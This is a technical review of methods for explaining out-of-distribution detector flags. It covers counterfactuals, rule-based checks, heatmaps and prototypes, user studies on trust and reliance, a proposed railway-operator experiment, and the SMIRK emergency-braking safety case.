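Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, define a counterfactual by the detector's own score. The changed image must score close to zero, which means normal, and must differ as little as possible from the original. They train a generator network to make such changes, with several demands at once:

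- The detector must give the new image the score the researchers ask for.
- Another network, trained to spot generated images, must find it hard to tell the new image from a real one.
- The generator must be able to reverse the change, and must leave an image alone if it already has the requested score.
- When the generator produces several versions, a further network must be able to tell the kinds of change apart.

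One test of counterfactual explanations used coloured digits, where an image counted as normal if its digit was red or was a 1. For a green 7, a heatmap highlighted the horizontal bar that distinguishes it from a 1. The counterfactuals were a green 1 and a red 7, which showed that changing either the shape or the colour would make the image normal. A heatmap can mark where something is wrong, but it can't show that the digit should be red.

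To check whether the detectors accepted the counterfactuals as normal, Liznerski and colleagues compared the counterfactuals' anomaly scores with those of normal test images. The ideal AUROC is 50%, which means the scores don't separate the two groups. Across three detectors, the AUROC was between 44% and 55% for CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, and between 56% and 62% for coloured digits. For plain handwritten digits it was between 72% and 82%, so the detectors still scored many of those counterfactuals as anomalous.

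A figure near 50% is weak evidence if the detector is poor. With a single normal class from CIFAR-10, one of the three detectors had an AUROC of only 55.4% on real anomalies, so a generator that changed nothing would also have scored near 50%. The change may also mean nothing to a person. On the same photographs, another detector scored the counterfactuals as normal even though they differed from normal images three times as much as real anomalies did, by a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. When the researchers trained their best CIFAR-10 detector on counterfactuals instead of real normal images, its AUROC fell from 96.0% to 59.0%.

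Counterfactuals can still expose a fault in a detector. Liznerski and colleagues trained one to recognise anomalous coloured digits using only blue examples. Its AUROC on anomalies of all colours was 75%, compared with 98% for a detector trained on a broad range of other images. The counterfactuals were roughly sensible for a blue 0 but not for a cyan 5 or a yellow 8, which suggests that the detector had mostly learned to react to blue.

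In *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023) use two steps to change an OOD input into an in-distribution one. Suppose a classifier separates triangles from circles, and its training data consist of red triangles and blue circles. A purple hexagon is far OOD. Changing its colour to blue makes it near OOD, because the colour is now familiar but the shape is not. Changing its shape to a circle then makes it in-distribution. The sizes of the two steps indicate how much of the unfamiliarity comes from features that matter for the class and how much comes from other features.

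Their formal requirement is weaker than the example suggests. Without OOD data to define a boundary, they ask only that the change bring the input closer to the training data:

D(x + δ) < D(x)

D is the distance from the ID data and δ is the change. If the detector flags every input with a distance above 5, a change that reduces the distance from 30 to 20 meets this requirement, but the detector still flags the input.

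Keshtmand and colleagues tested the method on five small tabular datasets, mostly medical, and measured how well a score based on bell curves could distinguish the counterfactuals from real ID examples. The AUROC was 0.860 for wines and 0.918 for a dataset of heart recordings, so most of those counterfactuals still looked unusual. It was 0.052 for diabetes, which means that a counterfactual looked more typical than a real example about 95% of the time. The paper treats a lower AUROC as a sign of more realistic counterfactuals, but the method had pushed the diabetes inputs towards the centre of the data, probably much further than was needed to undo a flag.

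The method's counterfactuals also depend on its own bell curves, so a detector that computes its score differently might classify every one of them differently. The method searches through combinations of features, which limits it to data with few variables. A generator like that of Liznerski and colleagues seems more suitable for the railway detector. Since ProtoDistVAE flags an image if either of its two scores is out of range, the generator would have to bring both below the threshold. The result would show one change that is enough to remove the flag, though perhaps not the only one or the smallest.

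### Flags that follow from a broken rule

The detector of Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, can give a reason because it reasons with explicit rules. For German traffic signs it uses three neural networks, which separately identify the type of sign, its colour and its shape. A rule then checks whether the answers fit together:

stop sign → red and octagonal

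There are 1,720 possible combinations of type, colour and shape, and the rules allow 43, one for each type of sign. The detector flags the image if the networks output any other combination. Otherwise, it relies on the average of the three networks' confidence scores.

These are three of the published examples:

| The image | Type reported | Colour and shape reported | Broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
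| Not a traffic sign | Priority Road, 100% confidence | red square | It should be yellow |
| A partly hidden real sign | Keep Right, 96% confidence | yellow square | It should be a blue circle |
| Not a traffic sign | Keep Left, 96% confidence | blue circle | None |

The image in the top row would have easily passed a confidence check. The rule causes the flag, and changing the reported colour to yellow would remove this reason for the flag. The operator can also check the reason by eye. If the image plainly shows a yellow sign, the colour network is wrong and the flag may be a false alarm.

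The middle row shows a sign that the classifier mislabelled. The flag is useful there but counts as an error in a test of OOD detection, because the image is in-distribution. In the bottom row, the networks found a combination that the rules allow, so only low confidence could have led to a flag.

For roughly a quarter of OOD images, no rule explains the decision, and a flag depends on the confidence scores. This estimate comes from the rules' AUROC of 86.08% when used alone. Because the rules give only a yes or no, their AUROC is the average of the share of ID images they accept and the share of OOD images they flag. If they accepted every ID image, they flagged about 72% of the OOD images. If they rejected a few ID images, they flagged slightly more.

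With those scores added, the AUROC was 99.85%. But averaging the three confidence scores without any rules already gave 99.77%, so most of the accuracy came from using three networks. The rules did reduce the FPR95 from 0.99% to 0.60%.

The rules took little work here because traffic law prescribes the colours and shapes, so nobody had to label the images by hand. For primates, Kirchheim and colleagues took rules from an existing hierarchy of concepts, such as "every gibbon is an ape" and "no ape is a monkey". This time the outputs of eight networks had to agree, and the rules made detection worse, lowering the AUROC from 95.9% to 92.2%. Of the ID images that the detector rejected, 46.8% had the wrong species label, compared with 18.6% of ID images overall.

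More networks lead to more false alarms, because a wrong answer from any one of them usually produces a forbidden combination. If each network is right 98% of the time and their errors are unrelated, three networks are all right 94% of the time, but eight are all right only 85% of the time. Kirchheim and colleagues point out that adding a rule can never turn a flag into an acceptance, so the system becomes less usable as it grows but not less safe in this respect. The extra false alarms are still a serious drawback on a railway, where genuine events are rare and false alarms already far outnumber genuine ones.

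Writing the rules would also be harder for a railway. People wear any colour and take many shapes, and a rule that every person has a visible head would flag passengers with umbrellas. Rules about where things can be, such as that a train must stand on rails, might work better, but checking that one would require another network to find the rails. The explanation would faithfully show which rule the networks' answers broke, but not why a network gave its answer.

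### A statistical test with pictures attached

*STOOD-X methodology* also makes its score interpretable, but does so with a statistical test. The detector finds the input's 500 nearest neighbours in latent space among training images of the predicted class. It then compares the input's distances to those neighbours with the neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. If the input belongs with those images, the two sets of distances should be similar.

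The comparison uses the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the distances and so makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Suppose the input's distances are 5, 6 and 7 and its neighbours' distances are 1, 2 and 3. If all six came from the same distribution, the input would have the three largest in one of 20 equally likely arrangements, so the p-value is 0.05. The method flags an input if its p-value is low. For near-OOD images on ImageNet, it ranked first of twelve methods with one network, with an AUROC of 81.9%, and third with the other network tested.

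The p-value measures how surprising the distances would be if the input belonged to the training distribution, but the paper describes it as a percentage indicating how likely the input is to belong. The two can differ greatly when OOD inputs are rare, because most flags are then false alarms. The p-values are also doubtful because the test assumes independent measurements, while all 500 distances are measured from the same point.

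A separate stage produces the explanation, which shows two of the neighbours and heatmaps that locate three strongly present features in all the images. For an OOD photograph with a p-value of 2%, which the classifier had labelled "fox", the feature that normally responds to a fox's face highlighted a stone. Another feature responded to stones in the background, which also appeared in the neighbouring fox photographs. This is a useful clue that the classifier relies on the background.

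It is much less clear that the display explains the flag. All three photographs contain stones, but a shared feature brings the input closer to its neighbours, and the detector flagged the input for being too far from them. The display also shows only two neighbours, which are a very small part of the calculation. When the detector used nine neighbours instead of 500, its AUROC for near OOD images fell from 81.7% to 72.3%. The paper states that the explanation is faithful to the detector's behaviour, but supports this with two worked examples and no measurement. One could test the claim by removing the highlighted features from the latent representation and checking whether the p-value changes more than it does after removing random features.

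### A heatmap that determines the score

In *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hornauer and Belagiannis avoid this gap by computing the score from the heatmap. A decoder receives the classifier's latent representation and predicted class and draws a map the size of the image. The detector takes the largest absolute colour value at each pixel and averages these values over the map. If the average exceeds the threshold, the detector flags the image.

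This is an excellent explanation by the three tests applied earlier to reconstructions. The score is computed from the map, two images with the same map must receive the same decision, and a large enough change to the map changes the decision. The method also detects well, with an AUROC of about 96% on CIFAR-10 with either of two networks and about 86% on CIFAR-100, higher than the rival methods in the main comparison.

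People can still misread the map, because they look for the brightest spot while the detector uses the average. Suppose each map has four pixels and the threshold is 0.3. A map with the values 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 averages 0.2, so the detector accepts the image despite the bright spot. A map with 0.4 everywhere averages 0.4, so the detector flags the image even though no part of the map stands out.

The meaning of the bright regions depends on how the decoder was trained. For ID images, the training target was an empty map. For OOD images, the target was the pixel-by-pixel difference between the image and its nearest neighbour in latent space among training images of the predicted class. If the OOD image is a red lorry and its nearest neighbour is a white car, the target is bright wherever the colours differ, including the sky. The decoder receives only the latent representation of a new image,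 so it has to predict where such differences would be.

In the published examples, the maps of OOD images are bright across the whole picture. When the researchers made a photograph of a horse two and a half times as bright, most of the map was bright but the horse's head stayed dark, which marks it as familiar. This looks reasonable, but it is one example. A stronger test would paste an unfamiliar object into a familiar scene and check whether the map is bright only there.

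The method also needs OOD images for training, and the CIFAR experiments used 10,000. With far fewer, performance dropped considerably for one of the two networks.

### Putting the reason into words

A sentence may be easier for an operator to use than a map or a list of distances, and a language model could write one for any of these detectors. How faithful the sentence is depends on what information the model is given. For a broken rule, it could read "labelled Priority Road, but the colour network reported red and the rule requires yellow". Every part of that sentence comes from the record of the decision, so a fixed template could produce it equally well.

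A model that receives only the flagged image has no such record. Given the image of the passenger with the umbrella, it may well cite the umbrella regardless of which detector flagged the image, so its explanation could be plausible without being faithful to the detector's decision.

Engineers could test whether the model's sentence describes the decision by giving the model records from two detectors that flagged the same image for different reasons. If the sentence stays the same, it describes the image and not the decision. They could also edit the umbrella out of the photograph and run the detector again to see whether the score falls below the threshold.

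## Do such explanations help people judge when to trust the system?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who has to act on it, so researchers also need to test explanations on people. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that showed people reconstructions or counterfactuals for OOD flags and measured what they did next. The sixteen radiologists who rated reconstructed brain scans had no flag to accept or dismiss. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people saw a model's class prediction with prototypes, similar examples or heatmaps.

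### Trusting a system and following it

Researchers use the word "trust" for several things. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stated trust from reliance. Stated trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Reliance is a behaviour, meaning how far the system's output changes what a person decides. Reliance is appropriate if the person follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

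People who say they trust a system may still rely on it very little. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), 327 people sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then did it again with a classifier's labels on display. Some participants also saw the words that had determined the label highlighted, some saw random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting. When the classifier was 97% accurate, people without highlighting stated the most trust, averaging 3.0 against 2.7 in the other two groups. But they changed a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one in only 6% of the cases where they could have, compared with 17% for people who saw random highlighting and 36% for those who saw real highlighting. These percentages rest on very few cases, because the classifier was seldom wrong, and the researchers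 call this measure ambiguous.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports a similar gap between stated trust and behaviour among people who checked X-ray images with an automatic aid. Certified screeners and novices did not differ significantly in stated trust, but certified screeners followed the aid more, by 1.3 and 1.6 standard deviations on two measures of behaviour.

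A finding that explanations increase stated trust is hard to interpret, because the increase is an improvement only if the system deserved more trust than it was getting. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found such an increase in four of seven studies of medical imaging. Eleven of the 57 studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported that clinicians' trust matched the system's competence.

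### Making errors more convincing

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on prototypes. Six radiologists judged how likely 36 lung nodules were to be malignant, with help from a model called Proto-Caps. For 12 nodules, they saw only the model's malignancy score. For another 12, they also saw scores for attributes such as roundness and edge sharpness. For the last 12, they saw all these scores and a prototype image for each attribute. Proto-Caps is normally right about 93% of the time, but the researchers chose the cases so that it was wrong in half of them.

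When the model was right, the radiologists were more accurate with both attribute scores and prototypes than with less or no explanation, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate with both. Attribute scores alone made little difference when the model was wrong. The radiologists also tended to report more confidence in wrong outputs when they were given more explanation, while their confidence in right outputs hardly changed. Proto-Caps computes its prediction from the nearest prototypes, so an explanation can be part of the decision and still make a wrong decision more persuasive.

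Six people are too few to estimate the size of this effect. The radiologists also worked from a single flat image, without the three-dimensional scan and patient history they normally have, which may have made them easier to sway. Five of the six said that the attribute scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) had far more participants, 349 in two experiments, but a less realistic task. People saw handwritten digits with a network's classifications and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each classification was correct. One group also saw the three most similar training images, which often made a mistake understandable. For example, if the network had misclassified a 6 as a 0, they saw training 0s that looked like 6s. The other group saw three unrelated digits.

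| | Similar examples | Unrelated digits | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classifications, experiment 1 | 1.82 | 1.62 | 3% |
| Wrong classifications, experiment 2 | 1.40 | 1.24 | 5% |

The effect is small, and both groups still firmly disagreed with the errors. Everyone can read digits, so the examples had little room to persuade people. They had no significant effect on ratings of correct classifications or on stated trust in the system. Stated trust depended on how many errors people saw. People who saw more errors also rated each one as slightly more correct, averaging 1.23 when 3% of the classifications were wrong and 1.93 when 30% were. Ford and colleagues did not measure reliance, because participants only rated the network's answers and made no decisions of their own.

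*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people can tell right predictions from wrong ones using explanations alone. Its 19 studies had 50 people each and mostly used photographs of birds, with the species names hidden. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With ProtoPNet's prototypes, they believed 73.2% of right predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones. With ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. ProtoPNet's explanations therefore gave people some help in spotting errors, while ProtoTree's gave almost none.

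In another task, people saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. When the model's prediction was correct, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues also tested two kinds of heatmap on wrong predictions. With the heatmap that had worked best on correct predictions, people's success rate fell from 71.2% to 26.4%.

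Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe predictions whether or not they are right. People in their study did believe many wrong predictions, but no group saw predictions without explanations, so the study doesn't show that the explanations caused this. (Such a group would have had nothing to go on, because the species names were hidden.) *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 33 physicians, half of whom trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation tested.

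Participants in the bird studies still liked having explanations. On average, they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

### Do people notice a bad explanation?

If explanations help people judge a system, a bad explanation should make them more cautious. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* with 1,058 people who guessed ages from photographs of faces. In the comparison below, one group worked alone and the others all saw predictions from the same model. Some of them also saw a heatmap of the pixels that had influenced the model. Others saw a heatmap from a different model that relied partly on the background, or a random one that highlighted areas away from the face.

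| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| The face only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and heatmap from the flawed model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |

The predictions helped, but none of the heatmaps changed accuracy significantly. Faulty heatmaps also did not significantly lower what Chu and colleagues call "trust" and this report calls reliance, meaning how close people's guesses were to the model's. People rated how reasonable the explanations seemed, giving the real heatmaps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the model had done "a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded right.

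The lack of a significant result doesn't prove that bad explanations have no effect, because the data are compatible with random heatmaps moving people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's, which would be a sizeable change. In the tweet experiment, however, random highlighting lowered stated trust in a 76% accurate classifier from 2.6 to 2.2. Perhaps people can spot an irrelevant highlighted word more easily than an irrelevant highlighted patch of skin.

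Neither experiment tried an explanation that was wrong but sensible. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for deciding which defendants to release on bail and made it use race and gender, which their participants had said such a model must not do. They then wrote simpler sets of rules that gave the same answer as the model about 97% to 99% of the time. Each of 41 participants saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

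| What people saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules that mention race and gender | 10% |
| Rules that leave out race and gender | 70% |
| Rules that leave them out and use prior jail terms and missed court dates instead | 88% |

The misleading rules could match the model so well because other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender. An explanation can therefore predict nearly all of a model's decisions without accurately describing how the model makes them. The participants, described as domain experts, were law students, with only about ten in each group. They also stated a hypothetical choice about the whole model and did not rule on individual defendants. The difference between the groups is still very large. When six other students could question the model from several angles, only one said they would trust it.

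### Clinicians with prototypes

Nicolson and colleagues measured stated trust, reliance and appropriate reliance in the same experiment. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of training images.

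| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice (reliance) | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first says 200 days, sees an estimate of 220 and settles on 213 has a weight of 0.65. Reliance counts as appropriate if the person used the model's estimate when it was better than their own, or did not use it when it was worse.

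The model's estimates clearly helped the clinicians. Adding prototypes made them slightly more confident but had no significant effect on anything else in the table. The clinicians always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of the small drop in error. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians could have improved by copying it.

Participants varied widely around these averages. With prototypes, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants made larger errors than before. People who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (a correlation of 0.74), but neither age nor experience predicted who these people would be.

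*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, calls this the only study of prototype explanations in which clinicians read images, although the experiment with six radiologists seems to be another. The survey recommends testing whether clinicians make better decisions with explanations than with predictions alone, and warns that even a faithful prototype may not help them.

### Where explanations helped

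The best result for explanations comes from a task close to OOD detection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had workers at a Siemens factory inspect 200 images of circuit boards, with about ten seconds for each. All the workers saw a quality score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. One group saw only the score, while the other also saw a heatmap of where the board differed from a faultless one. In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays under the same two conditions.

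Heatmaps improved the accuracy of people's final decisions by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). This accuracy matters more than how much people say they trust the system. The participants were professionals doing realistic work, with about 48 in the factory and 113 in the X-ray experiment, judging by the number of assessments.

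Heatmaps may have helped here, but not with ages, because people could check them here. If a heatmap highlights a corner of a circuit board, a worker can look there for a missing component. Highlighting the skin around someone's eyes doesn't reveal whether they are 40 or 50. By this reasoning, a residual map that locates an unfamiliar object should help a train operator more than a blurred reconstruction does. However, Senoner and colleagues had no group with random heatmaps, so their study can't show whether the correct locations helped or whether any heatmap would have.

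Davoodi and colleagues also found that people could use prototypes to predict a network's decisions. Participants saw ProtoPNet's ten most active prototypes, each with its class number and a score for how strongly it matched the image, and correctly guessed the network's chosen class 96% of the time. However, the study used only images for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision, and ten are often too few. Participants could also do well by counting which class number appeared most often. When other participants compared the prototypes with the matching parts of the image, they found only 40% of the pairs similar. So people could predict the network's answer without seeing why it matched the prototypes to the image, and they could do so without knowing whether the answer was correct.

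Evidence on whether prototypes work better than highlighted features is contradictory. Gallée and colleagues cite an experiment with tables and text in which examples accurately signalled to people that a prediction was unreliable, and disturbed their intuitions less than highlighted features did. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with highlighted X-ray features than with prototypes. The kind of task may matter too, since a radiologist can check a highlighted region directly.

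### Unfamiliar inputs

All these experiments either used only inputs like those the model had learned from or did not analyse unfamiliar inputs separately. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, included both kinds and compared them. Two of their tasks, based on the ICPSR and COMPAS datasets, were to predict whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release. The third was to identify someone's profession from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten ID and ten OOD cases. A defendant might be OOD because they were younger than those in the training data.

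| Task | Model, ID | People alone, ID | Model, OOD | People alone, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| COMPAS | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Professions | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

On ID cases, people with help from the model were less accurate than the model alone in all three tasks. On OOD cases the gap was smaller, but people with help never did significantly better than the model. These results give little reason to expect that a person will correct the system's mistakes whenever an input is unfamiliar. A person who takes over has to be good at the task, and people did little better than chance on the two sets of defendants.

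On ICPSR, and in some conditions on COMPAS, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the case was OOD. This did not happen in the profession task. Where agreement was lower, people seem to have sensed that something was off, even though the assistance did not warn them that a case was unfamiliar.

Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a case and see how the prediction changed, in effect making their own counterfactuals. Participants found this more useful than fixed highlighting in both tasks about defendants, but it did not make their decisions more accurate or reduce their agreement with wrong predictions. On ICPSR, people who had the interactive version throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often. They were also more likely to name age as an important factor and less likely to name prior convictions, so the tool may have strengthened their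 existing assumptions.

### Why a flag is different

An operator can accept or replace a class prediction, but when the system flags an input as OOD, it withholds its answer and the operator is expected to take over. Accepting a wrong class prediction can be dangerous. With an OOD flag, the dangerous mistake is dismissing a correct one, while accepting a false one usually just causes a delay, as when a train slows down for a hedge.

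Correct flags can also be much rarer than correct predictions. Let p be the share of flags that are correct, a the share of correct flags that the operator acts on, and b the share of false flags that the operator acts on. Then

share of right decisions = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Now suppose an explanation merely makes every flag more convincing, so that a and b both rise by 10 percentage points. The effect depends entirely on p:

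| Setting | Correct flags | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | 90% | +8 points |
| Chest X-rays | 62.5% | +2.5 points |
| Half the flags correct | 50% | none |
| Rare-event railway example | 2% | −9.6 points |

The first two percentages follow from the accuracy that Senoner and colleagues report for their systems. On the circuit boards, for example, the system flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards and three that had no defects. Workers could have improved by following the system more often, even if they got no better at recognising its errors. An explanation that only had this effect would make decisions worse in a control room where 49 out of 50 flags are false.

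Counting every decision equally is too simple for a railway, because ignoring a real obstacle may be far worse than slowing down for nothing. With 2% of flags correct, making people more willing to act on every flag does more good than harm if dismissing a correct flag is more than 49 times as bad as acting on a false one, which it could easily be. But an operator who should act on every flag doesn't need an explanation to decide whether to act, and engineers could have the train slow down automatically. An explanation is worth showing if it raises a more than b, or lowers b without lowering a.

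Reconstructions could lead operators to act on false alarms or to dismiss correct flags, and none of the experiments with class predictions indicates which would happen more often.

### A study that would answer the question

The participants should be people who would do the job, such as train operators, and the task should be the real one. They would see a camera image and a flag and have a few seconds to take over or let the train continue. The researchers would know what was in each image, so they could score every decision. Participants would be assigned at random to one of four groups:

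| Group | Shown with the camera image and the flag |
|---|---|
| Flag only | Nothing else |
| Real reconstruction | The detector's reconstruction of this image |
| Random reconstruction | The detector's reconstruction of a different flagged image |
| Scores | The two normalised scores and the threshold |

The random reconstructions would look as blurred and person-like as the real ones but contain no information about the image in question. As in the age experiment, everything else would stay the same, so any difference between the two groups would come from what the reconstruction shows. The group with scores tests an obvious alternative, but it may not do well. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports that, among 28 healthcare professionals, high confidence scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and less accurate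 diagnoses.

The images in a railway study should deliberately mix correct and false flags. The study could follow *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), which used 50 knee X-rays with 17 correct alarms, 7 false alarms, 18 correct all-clears and 8 misses. This mix gave participants reason to follow the system but also to doubt it. The railway study should include misses too, because reconstructions would appear only with flags, and operators might learn to relax when no flag appears.

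It is harder to choose what proportion of the flags should be false. By the usual statistical standard, detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of false flags that people act on takes about 400 judgements of false flags per group. The number needed is higher in practice because one person's judgements tend to be alike. Detecting a change of the same size for correct flags takes another 400. To get both sets of 400, a study would need 800 flags per group if half of them were correct, but 20,000 if only 2% were. Researchers could start with an even mixture to see whether reconstructions help at all, then run a longer study with realistic proportions, because people may stop looking carefully when nearly every flag is false.

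The main result should be the accuracy of the final decision, reported separately for correct and false flags, along with the time taken to decide. Stated trust should be measured in a questionnaire afterwards. Some participants would also decide before seeing the flag and then have a chance to change their minds, which would measure reliance. This should be a separate part of the study, because prompting people to think for themselves can itself reduce over-reliance. The analysis should also separate flags caused by the reconstruction error from those caused by the latent distance, because the reconstruction contributed only to flags caused by the reconstruction error.

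If real reconstructions led to better decisions than random ones, their content would be helping operators. If both improved decisions equally over the flag alone, the benefit would probably come from making people look longer, and a short delay or a prompt to check the image might work as well. If both made operators act on more flags, whether or not the flags were correct, the reconstructions would be increasing operators' trust without helping them judge which flags deserved it.

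## What may a safety case rest on such an explanation?

A trial of that kind would support only a claim about operators. To approve a train camera for service, an assessor needs an argument that runs from the training data to the operator's response. This argument, called a safety case, starts from a top claim, such as "the train will stop for obstacles on this line", and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

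In a safety case, the reasoning that links evidence to a claim matters as much as the evidence. If a train camera's detector caught 97 of 100 cows in tests, that supports the claim that it will catch most cows in service only if the test cows resembled those on the line. A good safety case states this premise so that others can challenge it. It also states the conditions under which its claims hold, called the operational design domain (ODD), which for a train camera might be daylight, dry weather and a maximum speed.

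### Where detection enters the life of a system

Hodge and colleagues find uses for OOD detection at every stage of development. When engineers write the requirements, they should give the detector measurable targets, such as a stated catch rate at a stated false alarm rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". During data collection, the same techniques can reveal gaps in the data and mislabelled images. During testing, the techniques can show which parts of the ODD the model has failed to learn, and the results can help engineers decide whether the software is ready for release. In service, the detector monitors for single odd inputs and for slow changes, such as crops growing around a farm robot. An alert may lead to a fallback, to retraining or to a revised safety case.

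The review says explanations should help engineers understand and manage OOD inputs, not just detect them. Explanations should also show where more data are needed, increase trust, and provide evidence when a safety requirement or assumption no longer holds. They should suit the person, the task and the system's level of autonomy. However, the review does not work out which claim a given explanation would support.

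### SMIRK, a published case with an autoencoder

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of an emergency-braking system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian. It decides in five steps:

1. Radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
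2. A neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian.
3. If it does, an autoencoder reconstructs the area around the pedestrian. It flags the image if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004.
4. Simple rules check that the result is physically possible. (Pedestrians do not fly.)
5. If nothing has ruled it out, the car brakes.

A flag therefore means that SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver in control. The designers identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the driver can't counteract. The autoencoder is meant to prevent the second hazard, which the designers call ghost braking.

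Standards such as ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard then in development, set out in general terms what a safety case must contain. Borg and colleagues point out that each organisation still has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. They followed a University of York process that requires 34 separate items of evidence and argument.

Several of SMIRK's claims rest on the autoencoder, including the claims that the system rejects inputs unlike its training data and that it responds acceptably to them. The evidence is measured error rates and simulated drives. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on images that the developers had not used. No claim depends on anyone looking at a reconstruction, and the paper notes that SMIRK's models "do not actively explain their outputs". The designers had the assessor in mind as the human reader, so they chose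 a simple accuracy measure over more elaborate ones.

These are the results of the independent test:

| Requirement | Limit | Without the autoencoder | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

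Adding the autoencoder let SMIRK meet all four requirements instead of failing the third, but it also made SMIRK miss nearly 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 m.

Across all distances, the autoencoder rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, of which 2,546 showed a man, 203 a child and 13 a woman. The only man in these test images was a construction worker. The training images contained one man in casual clothes, one in business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes, so the autoencoder probably reacted to the worker's appearance. The paper's log of known errors covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and poor performance at close range, but not the construction worker. This is a serious omission for a braking system because road workers work near moving cars.

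The autoencoder also removed 457 false detections, so only 14% of its rejections were useful. This is the base-rate problem again, because 97% of the test images showed a pedestrian. A wrong rejection can also have a lasting effect, because SMIRK continues to treat a rejected object as anomalous whatever later frames show.

The simulated drives did not expose the problem. Four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios involved the construction worker, and the team reran each with slightly altered numbers. SMIRK passed all eight runs. The autoencoder had rejected 3.8% of the worker's correctly detected images. If each run had that chance of a wrong flag, SMIRK would still pass all eight about 74% of the time.

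Reconstructions might have helped here, though not as evidence of safety. If the decoder had redrawn the worker in a business suit, a developer could have guessed why the errors for the worker were high. But a developer can find the problem just by counting the misses for each kind of pedestrian, and the paper's tables contain those counts.

The evidence that SMIRK rejects unfamiliar objects is narrow too. All of its OOD objects were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. When the designers plotted reconstruction errors against distance, they found that the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

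### Unfamiliar or likely to be wrong?

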